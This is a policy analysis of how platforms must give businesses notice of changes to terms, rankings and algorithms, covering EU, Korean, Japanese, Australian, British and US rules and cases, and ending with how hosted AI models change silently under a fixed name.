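The hypothetical shop can put a rough value on notice. Suppose it can cut €6,000 a month from its wages, rent and software, but needs two months to do it. If the marketplace closes its account without warning, the shop runs out of money before the savings begin. With two months' notice, it keeps earning its usual surplus while it makes the cuts, and reaches the closing date with €18,000 in the bank. It then loses €4,000 a month, so its money lasts another four and a half months. To survive longer, it must win €8,000 of monthly sales elsewhere, a third of what it lost.

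Whether a business can move to another platform depends on whether that platform reaches the same people. A seller of phone cases can choose among several marketplaces, but the Reddit app Apollo had no alternative because Reddit's conversations existed only on Reddit. A business that has to replace a retired AI model can usually at least switch to a successor from the same provider, although the successor may behave differently.

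Businesses can sometimes use the time before a change to object to it successfully. Apple postponed its app tracking rule after Facebook and others complained. But it kept the rule, and developers who wanted the rule itself changed had to rely on competition law, which took years. In August 2026, Apple agreed to redesign its prompts in Germany and give developers more flexibility in how they ask for consent (iClarified, *Apple Agrees to Rework App Tracking Transparency Prompts in Germany*, 2026). In September, it faced a £2 billion lawsuit in London on behalf of app developers (Tsai, *UK App Tracking Transparency Lawsuit*, 2026). The claim is that Apple set stricter requirements for other companies' apps than for its own services. Apple replied that it follows the same rules as every developer. A longer notice period in 2020 would not have resolved the developers' complaint about unequal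 treatment.

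## The European Union's notice rules for platforms

Developers who objected to Apple's tracking rule relied on competition law. Since July 2020, the EU's P2B Regulation has also required platforms to warn businesses before changing their terms, to give reasons for removing a business, and to describe how they rank businesses. It applies wherever the platform has its headquarters. It protects only businesses established in the EU that offer goods or services to consumers there, so Neil Moncrief's American shoe shop would have had no rights under it.

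The law's term for platforms is "online intermediation services". Search engines are a separate category with fewer duties, mainly because they usually have no contract with the websites they list.

### Changed terms

Article 3 requires a platform to send each affected business any proposed change to its terms, and to wait at least 15 days before applying it. The notice must come on a "durable medium", meaning the business can store it and later reproduce it unchanged. An email containing the new wording would qualify, but a link in a routine email probably would not, because the platform can rewrite the linked page.

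The notice period must be longer when businesses need more time to make technical or commercial adaptations. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, give the examples of a platform removing an entire feature or forcing businesses to reprogramme their services. The Regulation sets no figure for these cases, so a developer who thinks 30 days was too short for a rewrite has to argue that more time was needed.

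This arrangement largely avoids the dispute over what counts as a material change, because any change to the content or meaning of the terms requires notice and only editorial corrections are exempt. The notice period depends on the consequences for businesses, but even a small change requires 15 days.

A change that a platform makes without proper notice is void, as if it had never existed. A marketplace that raised its commission overnight would therefore have no valid basis for collecting the increase. Article 8 also forbids most retroactive changes.

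A business that dislikes the new terms may end its contract before the notice period runs out, but this right is of little use if it has no other platform to move to. The Regulation requires notice but not versioning, so the business has no right to stay on the old terms.

Sellers can also lose the notice period by accident, because the Regulation treats submitting new goods during the 15 days as agreeing to waive the rest of the period. A seller who adds products every day therefore gets almost no protection from the 15-day minimum. If the notice period is longer than 15 days because businesses must make significant technical adjustments, submitting new goods does not automatically waive it.

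Two exceptions remove the notice period. One applies when a law requires the platform to change its terms too quickly to give notice. The other covers an "unforeseen and imminent danger" from fraud, malware, spam, data breaches or other cybersecurity risks. For example, an app store could ban a newly discovered scam the same day, but it could not use this exception to introduce a new fee.

Apple announced its tracking rule ten months ahead but gave a final date only in the last week before it took effect, so whether developers had enough notice depends on when the notice period began. If the rule counted as a change to the App Store's terms, developers in the EU were entitled to more than 15 days, since they had to rewrite their apps. But the period runs from the day the platform notifies developers of the change, and the Regulation does not expressly require the platform to say when the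 change will take effect, so the early announcement may have been enough. Online shops without their own app had no contract with Apple and so no right to notice from it.

### Losing access

Under Article 4, a platform that ends its whole service to a business must send its reasons at least 30 days beforehand. It must cite the specific facts, including any third-party complaint, and the ground in its terms that it relied on. If the platform only restricts or suspends particular products, it may give its reasons when the restriction or suspension takes effect.

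For the hypothetical shop that depends on one marketplace, 30 days' notice would help but not be enough. Without notice, its money lasts about six weeks. With a month's notice, the shop earns another €2,000 before the closing date. It then loses €10,000 in the first month, before its cost cuts take effect, and €4,000 in each later month, so its money lasts about eleven weeks.

The 30-day notice period does not apply if a law requires the platform to act sooner, if national law allows immediate termination for a compelling reason, or if the platform can show that the business repeatedly broke its terms. The recitals mention counterfeits, fraud and unsafe products as typical cases. The platform must still normally send its reasons without undue delay, but it need not give reasons to a business whose whole account it has closed for repeated violations. These exceptions largely address Mandel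 and van Welsum's objection that more warning would help sellers of fakes.

A business can contest the decision through the platform's complaint system. If the platform reverses the decision, it must reinstate the business without undue delay and restore access to the data the business had before.

### Ranking

Article 5 requires a marketplace or app store to state in its terms the main parameters that determine ranking and explain why they matter more than others. A search engine must publish its main parameters and their relative importance on its own site, in plain language, and keep the description up to date. Both must explain how a business can pay to influence its position and what effect the payment has.

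Platforms need not disclose their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, help someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating the results. According to the recitals, though, a platform's commercial interests never justify keeping the main parameters secret, and the description should be based on actual data about how relevant each parameter is. The article also required the Commission to write guidelines on these descriptions, which it published in December 2020.

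A platform can follow these rules and still surprise the businesses that depend on it. Suppose a marketplace's terms list four main ranking parameters: match with the search, past sales, price and delivery time. The marketplace then triples the weight of delivery time. A seller who posts parcels twice a week falls from the first five results to the next five and loses a large share of its clicks. Unless the terms also gave the weights, the description is still accurate because the four parameters haven't changed, and the seller receives no warning.

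If the marketplace added a fifth main parameter, such as the share of orders that customers return, it would have to rewrite its terms and, under Article 3, give every seller 15 days' notice. A search engine must also revise its description when its main parameters change, but it may do so on the day of the change, without giving the websites it lists advance notice. A recital suggests that it should make these changes easy to identify, which would amount to a change log, but recitals only guide how courts read the law and do not impose duties.

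Sellers have a better claim when a platform singles them out. The recitals treat lowering the rank of one business's listing, or "dimming" it, as a restriction, and Article 4 entitles that business to a statement of reasons. No similar right exists for the thousands of businesses that may drop in rank when a platform changes its ranking formula for everyone.

Article 5 therefore does not guarantee that a business whose ranking falls will get the information it most needs, which is when the change was made and which kinds of page it was meant to affect. Google's announcement of its March 2024 core update gave more information than the article requires.

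### Preferential treatment and complaints

Many platforms sell their own products alongside those of the businesses that depend on them. Under Article 7, a platform must describe any advantage it gives its own goods or services, for instance in ranking, fees, or access to customer data or technical interfaces. Marketplaces and app stores must also give the main economic, commercial or legal considerations behind the advantage. The article does not forbid such advantages. An app developer who believes that a store favours its own apps can use the description as evidence, but needs competition law to make the store stop.

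Article 11 requires platforms to run a free complaint system. A business can complain about a breach of the Regulation, a technical fault or any other conduct by the platform that affects it, and the platform must answer each complaint individually within a reasonable time. Platforms must publish the number of complaints, their main types, the average handling time and the outcomes, and must check this information each year and update it if necessary. Small companies are exempt. Platforms must also name at least two mediators they are willing to use and pay a reasonable share of the cost of mediation.

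Article 15 leaves enforcement to the member states. Their penalties must be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but under the recitals states need not create a new authority, impose fines or have an authority open cases on its own initiative. A business in a country that leaves enforcement to the courts may therefore have to sue a platform it depends on for its income. The recitals recognise that lack of money and fear of retaliation can deter businesses from suing. Article 14 therefore allows trade associations and public bodies to go to court to stop a breach, so that no single business has to sue in its own name.

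### How well the rules have worked

The Commission reviewed the Regulation in 2023 and found that few platforms complied fully and few businesses knew their rights. Where platforms followed the rules, businesses benefited. The two problems reinforce each other, since a business that doesn't know about the 15-day notice period will not complain when a platform gives it less.

In the 2026 debate over the law, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands reported in their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* that awareness of these rights had since grown, as had complaints about platforms that ignored them. Some of the four had received a notable number of complaints about ranking and preferential treatment. They gave no figures, and they have some interest in keeping a law that their own authorities enforce. Their account is still compatible with the Commission's,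 because awareness can be low but rising.

Low compliance makes it hard to judge whether mandatory notice works. If many platforms never gave the required notice, a lack of improvement among businesses is weak evidence of what notice would have achieved. Complaint counts also don't measure how much money businesses saved by having 15 or 30 days to prepare.

### The proposal to repeal the Regulation

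On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the P2B Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend EU laws on privacy, data and cybersecurity. It did so because, in its view, two newer laws had made much of the Regulation redundant. These are the Digital Services Act, which regulates how online services deal with illegal content and with their own users, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers.

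The Digital Services Act does overlap in part, since it already requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a user's content, to set out the main parameters of their recommendation systems, and to inform users of significant changes to their terms. But it sets no fixed notice period for those changes and has no equivalent of the 30 days' notice before termination.

The Commission proposed keeping Articles 4, 11 and 15 and three definitions until the end of 2032. The requirements for 15 days' notice of changed terms, ranking descriptions and disclosure of preferential treatment would have ended earlier.

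The four governments accepted that the EU should remove clear overlaps but argued that the proposal went too far, and went through the articles one by one. The table compares their objections with the Commission's plan and the last detailed version of the compromise from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws.

| Article | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Objection of the four governments | Council compromise, June 2026 |
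|---|---|---|---|
| 3: terms and notice | Repeal | Businesses would lose advance notice, the right to leave on that ground and the rule that makes non-compliant terms void | Keep |
| 4: restriction and termination | Keep until end of 2032 | Without 30 days' notice, a business could not prepare or contest the decision before losing access | Keep until end of 2032 |
| 5: ranking | Repeal | National authorities could no longer handle ranking complaints, and small firms would find it harder to get help | Keep |
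| 7: preferential treatment | Repeal | Platforms could favour their own products in secret, and authorities would lose a way of detecting it | Keep |
| 10: limits on offering better terms elsewhere | Repeal | Most platforms are not gatekeepers and could impose such limits without explaining them | Delete |
| 11: complaints | Keep until end of 2032 | The Digital Services Act's complaint system covers only illegal content and alleged breaches of a platform's terms | Keep until end of 2032 |
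| 15: national enforcement | Keep until end of 2032 | Businesses could no longer turn to an authority in their own country | Keep |

The objections are strongest for platforms that are not gatekeepers. The Digital Markets Act does not cover them, and the Digital Services Act gives the main responsibility to the country where the platform is established, so a Dutch seller with a complaint against a platform based in Ireland would depend largely on the Irish authority. The four governments overstated one point when they wrote that businesses would no longer hear of changed terms in advance. The Digital Services Act would still require platforms to give some information about significant changes, but they would have more freedom over when to send it.

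They also called the saving in administrative work marginal, without giving an estimate. An impact assessment could have settled the matter, but the Commission had not produced one for the package. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), its absence made the negotiations harder.

### Where the negotiations stand

National governments moved a long way towards the four. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, replaced the repeal with an amendment. Articles 3, 5, 7 and 15 would stay in force without an end date. Articles 4 and 11 would lapse on 1 January 2033. Articles 6, 8 to 10, 12 to 14 and 16 to 18, along with two definitions, would lapse as soon as the new law entered into force.

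In June the Council's negotiators kept this list and added only Article 18(1), which requires a review of the Regulation every three years. The title of a later June draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), includes the P2B Regulation among the laws to be amended.

Member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position most likely keeps the June list, but this is an inference. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the late changes concerned trade secrets and a report on the burden that privacy law places on small companies. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* described the position's rules on privacy, cookies and cybersecurity but did not mention platforms and their business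 users.

If the June list is kept, a business in 2033 would still be entitled to 15 days' notice of a new clause in its contract, but no longer to 30 days' notice before the platform closed its account. Article 8's ban on most retroactive changes would already have ended, although Article 3 would still prevent a platform from applying new terms before the notice period was over.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before it can negotiate with the Council, and by 25 October it had neither done so nor set a date for a vote. Its civil liberties and industry committees had published a joint draft report in June, which MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) summarised as mainly concerned with data, privacy and cybersecurity. Members had since tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package.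 A Council of the EU note records that in March the heads of government urged the lawmakers to agree on simplification before the end of 2026, so by late October little time remained. Until the new law takes effect, the whole P2B Regulation continues to apply.

### Why the Regulation does not reach most model APIs

This law would not have entitled the developers of the trauma survivors' app to notice when Google redirected the old Gemini name, even if they had been based in the EU. A service counts as an online intermediation service only if it meets three conditions. It must be an online service that EU law classes as an information society service. It must allow businesses to offer goods or services to consumers, with the aim of helping the two sides start direct transactions. And it must be provided under a contract with those businesses.

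A model API is an online service, and the developer usually has a contract with the model provider, but the second condition is an obstacle. Google's model generated answers for the app but did not bring it users, so the app had to find its own.

A model probably does not allow a developer to offer something to consumers, in the Regulation's sense, just because the app could not work without it. Otherwise, a web host or an electricity supplier would be a platform too. The Regulation's exclusion of payment services also weighs against treating a model as a platform. Payment services take part in the sale itself, which a model normally does not, yet they are excluded because they are only auxiliary to it. The recitals exclude services between businesses that are not offered to consumers, as well as technical interfaces that merely connect hardware and applications.

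A developer that sells its app through an app store is therefore entitled to 15 days' notice before the store changes a clause in its terms. But this Regulation does not require the model provider to give any notice before changing how the app's most important component behaves. The Regulation can cover a social network's dealings with businesses that sell through it, but the independent apps that Twitter and Reddit cut off or priced out in 2023 probably had no right to notice under it, because they used the networks' APIs to build their products and reached their users elsewhere.

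The Regulation covers a model provider if it also runs a marketplace. If the provider opened a store inside its chatbot and contracted with businesses to let them sell to consumers there, it would probably have to give them the same notice as any other app store must. The rules would cover only the store, not a separate API sold to developers.

AI products that help consumers shop or search are harder to classify. In a March 2026 article for the University of Chicago's *ProMarket*, Jan-Frederick Göhsl examined the two definitions that the Digital Markets Act borrows from the P2B Regulation. An AI shopping agent may not be an online intermediation service, because it can buy something from a retailer's website for its user without any contract between the agent's provider and the retailer. An AI system that answers questions may not be an online search engine if it generates its answers from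 the model alone and gives no explicit references to websites.

Göhsl also argues that the platform must have a contract with both the business and the consumer. The Regulation requires only the contract with the business, so the gap for agents is somewhat narrower than he suggests. An agent could qualify if its provider has contracts with retailers, even if the shopper has a contract only with the shop.

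Göhsl proposed using the repeal of the P2B Regulation to close these gaps. The Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from that regulation, so he argued that lawmakers would have to write new ones and could extend them to AI agents and answer engines. But lawmakers are under less pressure to write new definitions than he implies. The Commission's proposal would have kept the borrowed ones until the end of 2032, and the Council's compromise keeps them with no end date. New definitions of the kind he proposed would also do little for an ordinary downstream developer, who buys answers from a model provider and finds customers without its help.

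## Rules and court rulings on ranking changes in Korea, Japan, Australia, Britain and the United States

The EU requires platforms to describe how they rank businesses, but not to warn a business before changing the weights in the ranking formula. Korea's competition authority and a restaurant chain in Japan challenged ranking changes after they were made, and judges had to decide whether the changes were unfair. Australia, Britain and a US court instead required platforms to tell others about certain changes. Enforcing those duties requires showing that the rule covers the change, not that the change was unfair.

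### Naver's shopping and video search

Naver runs South Korea's biggest search engine. Its shopping search lists products from many online marketplaces, including its own, Smart Store. South Korea's competition authority, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), found that Naver had changed the ranking formula in its own favour at least six times between 2012 and 2015, according to The Korea Times' *Naver's foul play* (2020). One change, in February 2012, pushed down competitors' goods two months before Naver opened its own shopping service.

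Joo, a reporter for Asia Economy, wrote that Naver had given its own services a weighting of 1.5, and that its market share rose from 12.7% to 26.2% in three years. The rise is consistent with the KFTC's case but doesn't prove it, since Naver could have gained sellers and shoppers for other reasons. Naver did not tell rival marketplaces about the changes. The KFTC fined the company 26.6 billion won, about $23 million, and wrote in a paper for the OECD that Naver had "secretly manipulated" its results.

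Naver replied that it had improved its shopping search more than 50 times and that none of the changes was meant to exclude anyone (Asia Economy's *Naver Responds to Fair Trade Commission Fine*). It also argued that it competed with price-comparison sites, not marketplaces. In December 2022 the Seoul High Court rejected this argument, treated price comparison and marketplaces as separate markets, and upheld the fine (Asia Economy's *Naver Loses Lawsuit to Cancel 26.6 Billion KRW Fine and Corrective Order*).

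On 16 October 2025 the Supreme Court sent the case back. The judges reasoned that search companies routinely improve their formulas step by step, and that the KFTC could not infer an intent to harm competition from five changes picked out of dozens (IFLR1000). They also held that a dominant platform has no general duty to treat other companies' products like its own. According to BizHankook's summary, the court held that favouring one's own products is not illegal in principle.

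The argument that investigators pick out the changes that help a company's own products has some merit, but it is much more relevant to intent than to harm. If a company makes 50 changes and each is as likely to help its own products as to hurt them, about 25 will help, and an investigator can easily find five. But chance does not explain a bonus that applies only to the company's own products. If a rival loses sales because of that bonus, the harm is the same however many harmless changes the company also made.

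The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Seoul High Court, where it resumed on 30 April 2026, 14 years after the change of February 2012 (Lee, 2026, *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand*).

A smaller case, over video search, was partly about notice. The KFTC accused Naver of giving extra points to its own videos and of telling its own video service, but not rival services, about a change in the formula. A service that knows how the formula has changed can rework its titles and descriptions before its rivals do. The KFTC fined Naver 200 million won, but in February 2023 the Seoul High Court cancelled the fine and part of the KFTC's order (Heo, in *Court Cancels Naver Fine Over 'Video Algorithm Distortion'*).

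The Supreme Court later dismissed the allegation that Naver had favoured its own videos. According to Digital Today, it accepted that giving extra weight to videos of assured quality could benefit consumers. The offence also required viewers to mistake the favoured videos for much better ones, and the court found no proof that they had. This test is demanding because a platform can shift a great deal of business through ranking without misleading anyone about quality. Ursu's shuffled hotel lists, described earlier, showed that hotels placed higher get more clicks whatever their quality.

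Korean lawmakers and the KFTC responded to the shopping ruling by backing new platform bills (MLex's *South Korean lawmakers rally behind platform bills after Supreme Court's Naver ruling*). Truth on the Market, a competition-law blog critical of the KFTC's approach, called the ruling a "resounding defeat" for a policy borrowed from the EU.

### Tabelog and the barbecue restaurants

Tabelog is Japan's most widely used restaurant-review site. In May 2019 its operator, Kakaku.com, changed its scoring formula, which lowered the scores of chain restaurants across the board. Hanryumura, which runs the Korean barbecue chain KollaBo, said that 21 of its outlets had lost up to 0.45 points each and that customers stopped coming. It sued in 2020, asking for about ¥639 million and an order against using the new formula.

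In June 2022 the Tokyo District Court awarded ¥38.4 million, 6% of the claim. It ruled that Kakaku.com had abused its superior bargaining position, which Japanese law prohibits to protect businesses from stronger trading partners. The Japan Fair Trade Commission had told the court that the algorithm change might be such an abuse towards restaurants that paid to subscribe to Tabelog and depended on it. The law firm Jones Day (2022) described this as the first case in which a Japanese court found a platform's unilateral algorithm change illegal.

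The court refused to stop Kakaku.com from using the formula. It expected the loss of sales to fade as diners took the new scoring into account when choosing a restaurant (The Japan Times (2022)). That is plausible for a published score, which regular users can learn to read differently, but less so for a position in a list, where customers see only the new order and have no score to reinterpret.

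Both sides appealed, and in January 2024 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award, as Nordot reported. The judges found the change reasonable because it corrected a mismatch between the scores and consumers' opinions of the restaurants, and they found that it had a limited effect on competition among restaurants. The Supreme Court has since dismissed Hanryumura's appeal (Particle's *Japan's Top Court Rejects Appeal in Tabelog Ratings Dispute, Confirming Platform's Win*).

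Kakaku.com reportedly disclosed the algorithm to Hanryumura during the lawsuit, which Legal 500 calls uncommon. But the disclosure came after the damage and didn't change the result.

Lawsuits like these are too slow to save a business. The High Court ruled four years and eight months after Tabelog's change, whereas the hypothetical shop of the earlier sections runs out of money 22 weeks after its fall in the rankings. The outcome also depends on whether the platform had a good reason for the change. Jones Day advised platforms planning an update in Japan to weigh the interests of those affected and document the benefits. Following this advice will help a platform defend itself in court without giving restaurants any more information about the change.

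### Australia's unused notice rule

Australia included a notice requirement in its news bargaining code, a law intended mainly to make large platforms pay for news. The first draft, in 2020, would have required Google and Facebook to give news organisations 28 days' notice of significant algorithm changes, including changes to the ranking of paywalled news (iTnews' *Google, Facebook asked to give insider access to algorithmic changes*). The final law, the Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021), reduced the period to 14 days.

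The duty applies only if a planned change passes two tests. Its dominant purpose must be to alter how the service distributes content in an identified way, which excludes routine maintenance and changes that make the algorithm faster. It must also be likely to have a significant effect on the traffic the service sends to registered news businesses as a group. The platform must then describe the change and its effect to each of those businesses in terms they can readily understand, but it does not have to reveal trade secrets. If the change relates to a matter of urgent public interest, the platform may give this notice up to 48 hours after making the change.

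The words "as a whole" remove much of the protection, because the Act requires platforms to disregard whether a change shifts traffic from one registered news business to another. Google's core updates broadly had that effect on European newspapers in Calzada and colleagues' study. An Australian newspaper that lost a third of its search visitors to other Australian newspapers would have had no right to a warning.

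The duty has not bound any platform, because it applies only to those that the Treasurer designates, and the ACCC, Australia's competition authority, still listed none in June 2026. A platform facing designation must get 30 days' written notice, twice what it would have to give newspapers. The ACCC considers the threat of designation effective because Google and Meta, Facebook's owner, reached more than 30 agreements with news businesses. Those agreements were about payment, though, and are not evidence that anyone received notice of an algorithm change.

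The Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) noted that a platform could also escape the code by removing news from its service. In August 2026 the government closed that gap with a levy of 2.75% on the Australian digital advertising revenue of large search and social media companies, which they can reduce by making deals with news businesses. The scheme, which the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) describes in terms of charges, offsets and grants, increases the pressure to pay for news but does not help a newspaper find out why it has lost visitors.

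### Britain's requirements for Google Search

The British rule is the most detailed of its kind. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company's conduct. On 17 June 2026 it imposed the requirement set out in its *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Google must comply by 17 December 2026, and the requirement runs until October 2030 unless the CMA changes or revokes it.

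Google must publish information in advance about any "material change" to its ranking criteria, policies or procedures. The CMA defines two kinds. With an "actionable change", publishers can act to avoid or reduce the effect on their ranking, and Google must announce it at least 30 business days (about six weeks) ahead. A "significant and explainable change" may shift rankings a great deal, but site owners can take no specific step in response. Google must announce it 15 business days ahead if it can explain what is changing and why. The notice period ends when the UK rollout begins.

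A penalty for back-button hijacking, in which a page interferes with the browser's back button, is an example of an actionable change. Google's 2019 adoption of BERT, a system for understanding queries better, would have been a significant and explainable change.

These two notice periods match two different benefits. If the hypothetical shop can fix what the new rule penalises, six weeks' notice could spare it the whole loss. If it can't change its ranking, notice saves it only the cost of looking for a fault that isn't there. The CMA reasoned similarly in its decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026). It had first proposed 30 business days' notice for every material change, but accepted Google's argument that notice is worth less to publishers who can't act on it. Some businesses had asked for three to six months' notice before major changes.

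"Publisher" means anyone who makes content available on the web, and the rule covers results shown to people in the UK, including links in AI Overviews. Neil Moncrief's shoe shop would count as a publisher under this rule, though it would have had no rights under the EU's law.

It is less clear that Moncrief would have been warned. At a roundtable, the CMA told businesses that its draft would require 30 business days' notice of core updates, which had hurt many of them. The final definitions don't name core updates in general. The CMA's decision does list one update to Google Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles, and the BERT example suggests the CMA takes a wide view. But the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* leave out "general ranking improvements". If Google describes its next core update as a general improvement, it could argue no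 notice is due. The CMA would then have to take up the matter itself.

Publishers can complain to Google after a material change, and if at least 50 do so within 30 business days of the end of the rollout, Google must pass the details to the CMA. The process excludes complaints about the purpose of the change and complaints that are only about one publisher's place relative to another's. It is designed to find damage to whole markets, so the hypothetical shop could not use it to get its own position back.

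The Professional Publishers Association welcomed the requirement but objected to its six-month exemption for experiments with new search features, saying it gives Google too much room to make damaging changes (Press Gazette). In fact, the exemption suspends only the rule that Google must rank its own services by the same criteria as other companies' services, and the notice duty still applies. Before deciding to launch a change, however, Google may test it on a small share of British searches without telling anyone outside the company.

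Google also argued that the CMA had understated the costs and had too little evidence for the benefits. The CMA replied that an increase of less than 0.01% in the value of Google's search service would be enough for the benefits to outweigh the costs. That threshold is low, but it is only a break-even estimate, and no one has yet measured what businesses will save.

### Ad auctions in the United States

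The American rule concerns advertisements and came out of a monopoly case. When someone searches Google, an automatic auction decides which text advertisements appear and what each advertiser pays per click. Google runs the auction and can adjust it to raise prices even when bids stay the same.

In August 2024 the federal court in Washington found that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and in search text advertising. According to PPC Land's report, the court found that advertisers could tell from their bills that Google's prices were rising, but they put it down to the ordinary "noise" of the auctions, and few left. Suppose an advertiser pays about $1.00 a click, and the price moves by 10 cents either way from week to week. Five increases of 2 cents would each be hidden by that movement, although together they add 10% to the bill. Gradual changes like these are the strongest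 reason for a disclosure duty, because the people who pay for them can't detect them and so can't complain or go elsewhere.

The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), filed on 5 December, requires Google to report auction changes periodically to the governments that sued and to a technical committee that helps oversee the judgment. For each change, Google must include its public disclosure or explain why none is needed. According to The Current, the judge wanted to stop Google from raising prices by "secretly fine-tuning" its auctions.

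The judgment contains no advance notice period. It left the governments to propose later which types of change Google must report and how often. Google need not report experiments on part of its traffic, but it must disclose any change that results from them. Public disclosures must not reveal trade secrets.

The judgment creates no similar duty for unpaid results, so this part of it does not help an American shop that falls in Google's rankings.

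### The duties compared

| Rule | Trigger | Notice period | Who is told | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, news bargaining code (2021) | Planned change meant to alter how content is distributed and likely to affect news traffic significantly as a whole | 14 days before, or up to 48 hours after if urgent | Each registered news business | Routine maintenance, speed improvements, trade secrets | No platform designated by June 2026 |
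| Britain, actionable change (2026) | Change that publishers can respond to | 30 business days | The public | Everyday improvements, information that could aid manipulation or seriously harm Google's business, small tests before launch | Applies from 17 December 2026 |
| Britain, significant and explainable change (2026) | Possible large shifts in ranking that Google can explain | 15 business days | The public | As above | Applies from 17 December 2026 |
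| United States, *Final Judgment* (2025) | Changes to the text-ad auction that meet set parameters | None; periodic reports | The suing governments and the technical committee, and the public where needed | Experiments, trade secrets | Parameters left to a later proposal |

None of these duties gives a business the right to stay on the old ranking, even temporarily, so businesses are left with notice and disclosure. A platform could hardly offer such a right, since two sellers can't both be first for the same search.

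### The argument that notice helps spammers

The main argument against these duties, made by Google, is that they could slow down improvements to search and expose its systems to manipulation. When Australia proposed 28 days' notice, Google's *13 things you need to know about the News Media Bargaining Code* (2020) said the company would have to wait that long before releasing new defences against spam or fixing things that had broken. Google had made 3,620 updates to its search algorithms in the previous year, about ten a day. It also warned in an open letter that the draft code would help news outlets "artificially inflate their ranking", according to Swinburne University's *Google's 'open letter' is trying to scare Australians* (2020). Google (2026) raised both concerns again about some of the proposals in Britain.

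The risk that a notice will help people manipulate rankings depends on what it contains. A search engine can't directly observe whether a page is useful, so it relies on signals that tend to accompany useful pages. Suppose Google wants to favour product reviews by people who have handled the product, and uses a new signal to identify those reviews. A spammer has 10,000 pages, can fake any one signal on all of them for €10,000, and would earn €80,000 from a higher ranking if the faked signal were the new one.

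If Google names the signal, the spammer fakes it and makes a profit of €70,000. If Google keeps quiet and any of 20 signals could be the right one, a guess has a 1 in 20 chance of success and is worth €4,000 on average, but costs €10,000. Faking all 20 would cost €200,000. If Google announces only the signal's purpose and this narrows the possibilities to ten, a guess is worth €8,000 and still loses money. Guessing becomes profitable only when fewer than eight possibilities remain.

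Publishing a ranking formula therefore invites manipulation, but a platform can usually state the purpose of a change safely unless the purpose is specific enough to reveal the signal. The British notes similarly require Google to state the outcome or objective of a change to its key ranking criteria, but not the "proxy signals" behind its scores. Google may also withhold information that could lead to manipulation. If it withholds information because disclosure could seriously harm its business, it must tell the CMA what it left out and why. The Australian and American rules protect trade secrets.

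Some rules penalise conduct, and a spammer's best response to these is to comply, as Google wants. For example, a site can avoid a penalty for hijacking the back button only by stopping the practice. Google announced that policy two months before enforcing it, and told the CMA that 30 business days would give publishers ample time for actionable changes in general. So by 2026 Google was disputing less whether to give notice than how long the notice period should be and what the notice should contain.

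Secrecy also hurts small honest businesses more than it hurts spammers. A spammer with thousands of disposable pages can alter a few hundred, see how their rankings change and work out roughly what the formula rewards, but a shop with one website can't safely experiment on it. This weakens the case for disclosing nothing, though it doesn't mean that Google should publish its weights, since spammers would then no longer need to experiment.

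The complaint about delay is harder to answer. Most of Google's ten updates a day are minor, and all the rules either exempt those or don't cover them. But a defence against a new kind of spam may be urgent, and the spam keeps working during the notice period. Australia lets a platform act first and explain within 48 hours if the matter is of urgent public interest. The British requirement has no such clause. Google could withhold details that would help spammers, but the text doesn't expressly let it shorten the 30 business days. An emergency exception with a duty to explain afterwards would be clearer.

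Another flaw in the Australian design, as Google rightly pointed out, was that only registered news businesses would receive the notice. To register, a company normally needs annual revenue above A$150,000 and a main purpose of producing news. A blogger or shop competing in the same search results would learn of the change only from its effects. The KFTC made a similar complaint about Naver's video search, though there the favoured party was Naver's own service. Public notice, as in Britain, avoids this problem.

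No platform has yet had to give notice under the Australian or British rules, so these arguments about its effects are untested. Evidence should start to arrive in 2027. In the first year, Google must report to the CMA every six months, listing each material change, when it published the information and when the change took effect in the UK. If Google launches some changes in other countries weeks before Britain, researchers could compare the amount of spam in British results with that elsewhere during the gap.

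## How a hosted model changes while its name stays the same

The British rule on search rankings assumes that Google decides on a change, knows its date and can announce it. Some changes to hosted AI models fit that description, but others are faults that the provider discovers only weeks later, from customers' complaints. In both cases, the model name in the customer's code stays the same.

### One request, step by step

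Suppose an online shop uses a hosted model to process 40,000 customer emails a day. For each email, the shop's software sends the provider a model name, the text of the email and an instruction to return the order number and the complaint in a fixed format. This request passes through several components, and the provider can change each of them separately.

The provider's computers first look up the model name. If the name is an alias, the shop may be unable to find out which snapshot it is getting. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine model providers and found that only two publish a central list of aliases and the snapshots behind them.

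The provider then routes the request, choosing the servers that will handle it and sometimes the model. Its servers may differ in their chips and settings. None of the nine providers reports the route in its answers.

The provider may add a system prompt to the customer's request, with instructions that set the model's tone, format or caution. Customers usually can't read these instructions. FINOS notes that editing them can change the answers even if the customer's own text stays the same.

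Safety filters are programs, separate from the model, that check the request, the answer or both, and can block them. Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not. An email describing an injury from a faulty product might therefore get an answer on one service and be blocked on the other, even though both run the same model.

If the shop lets the model search the web or read attachments, the provider also supplies the search engine and turns the files into text. The Chinese model provider DeepSeek opened these functions to developers in November 2026, according to its *Change Log* (2026). Search results change from day to day, so the answers can change even when nothing else does.

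The request now reaches the model's weights, which determine how likely each possible next word is. A provider can train the weights further without changing the model's name. On 31 July 2026, DeepSeek began serving a retrained version of V4 Flash, with the same size and design, under the existing name "deepseek-v4-flash".

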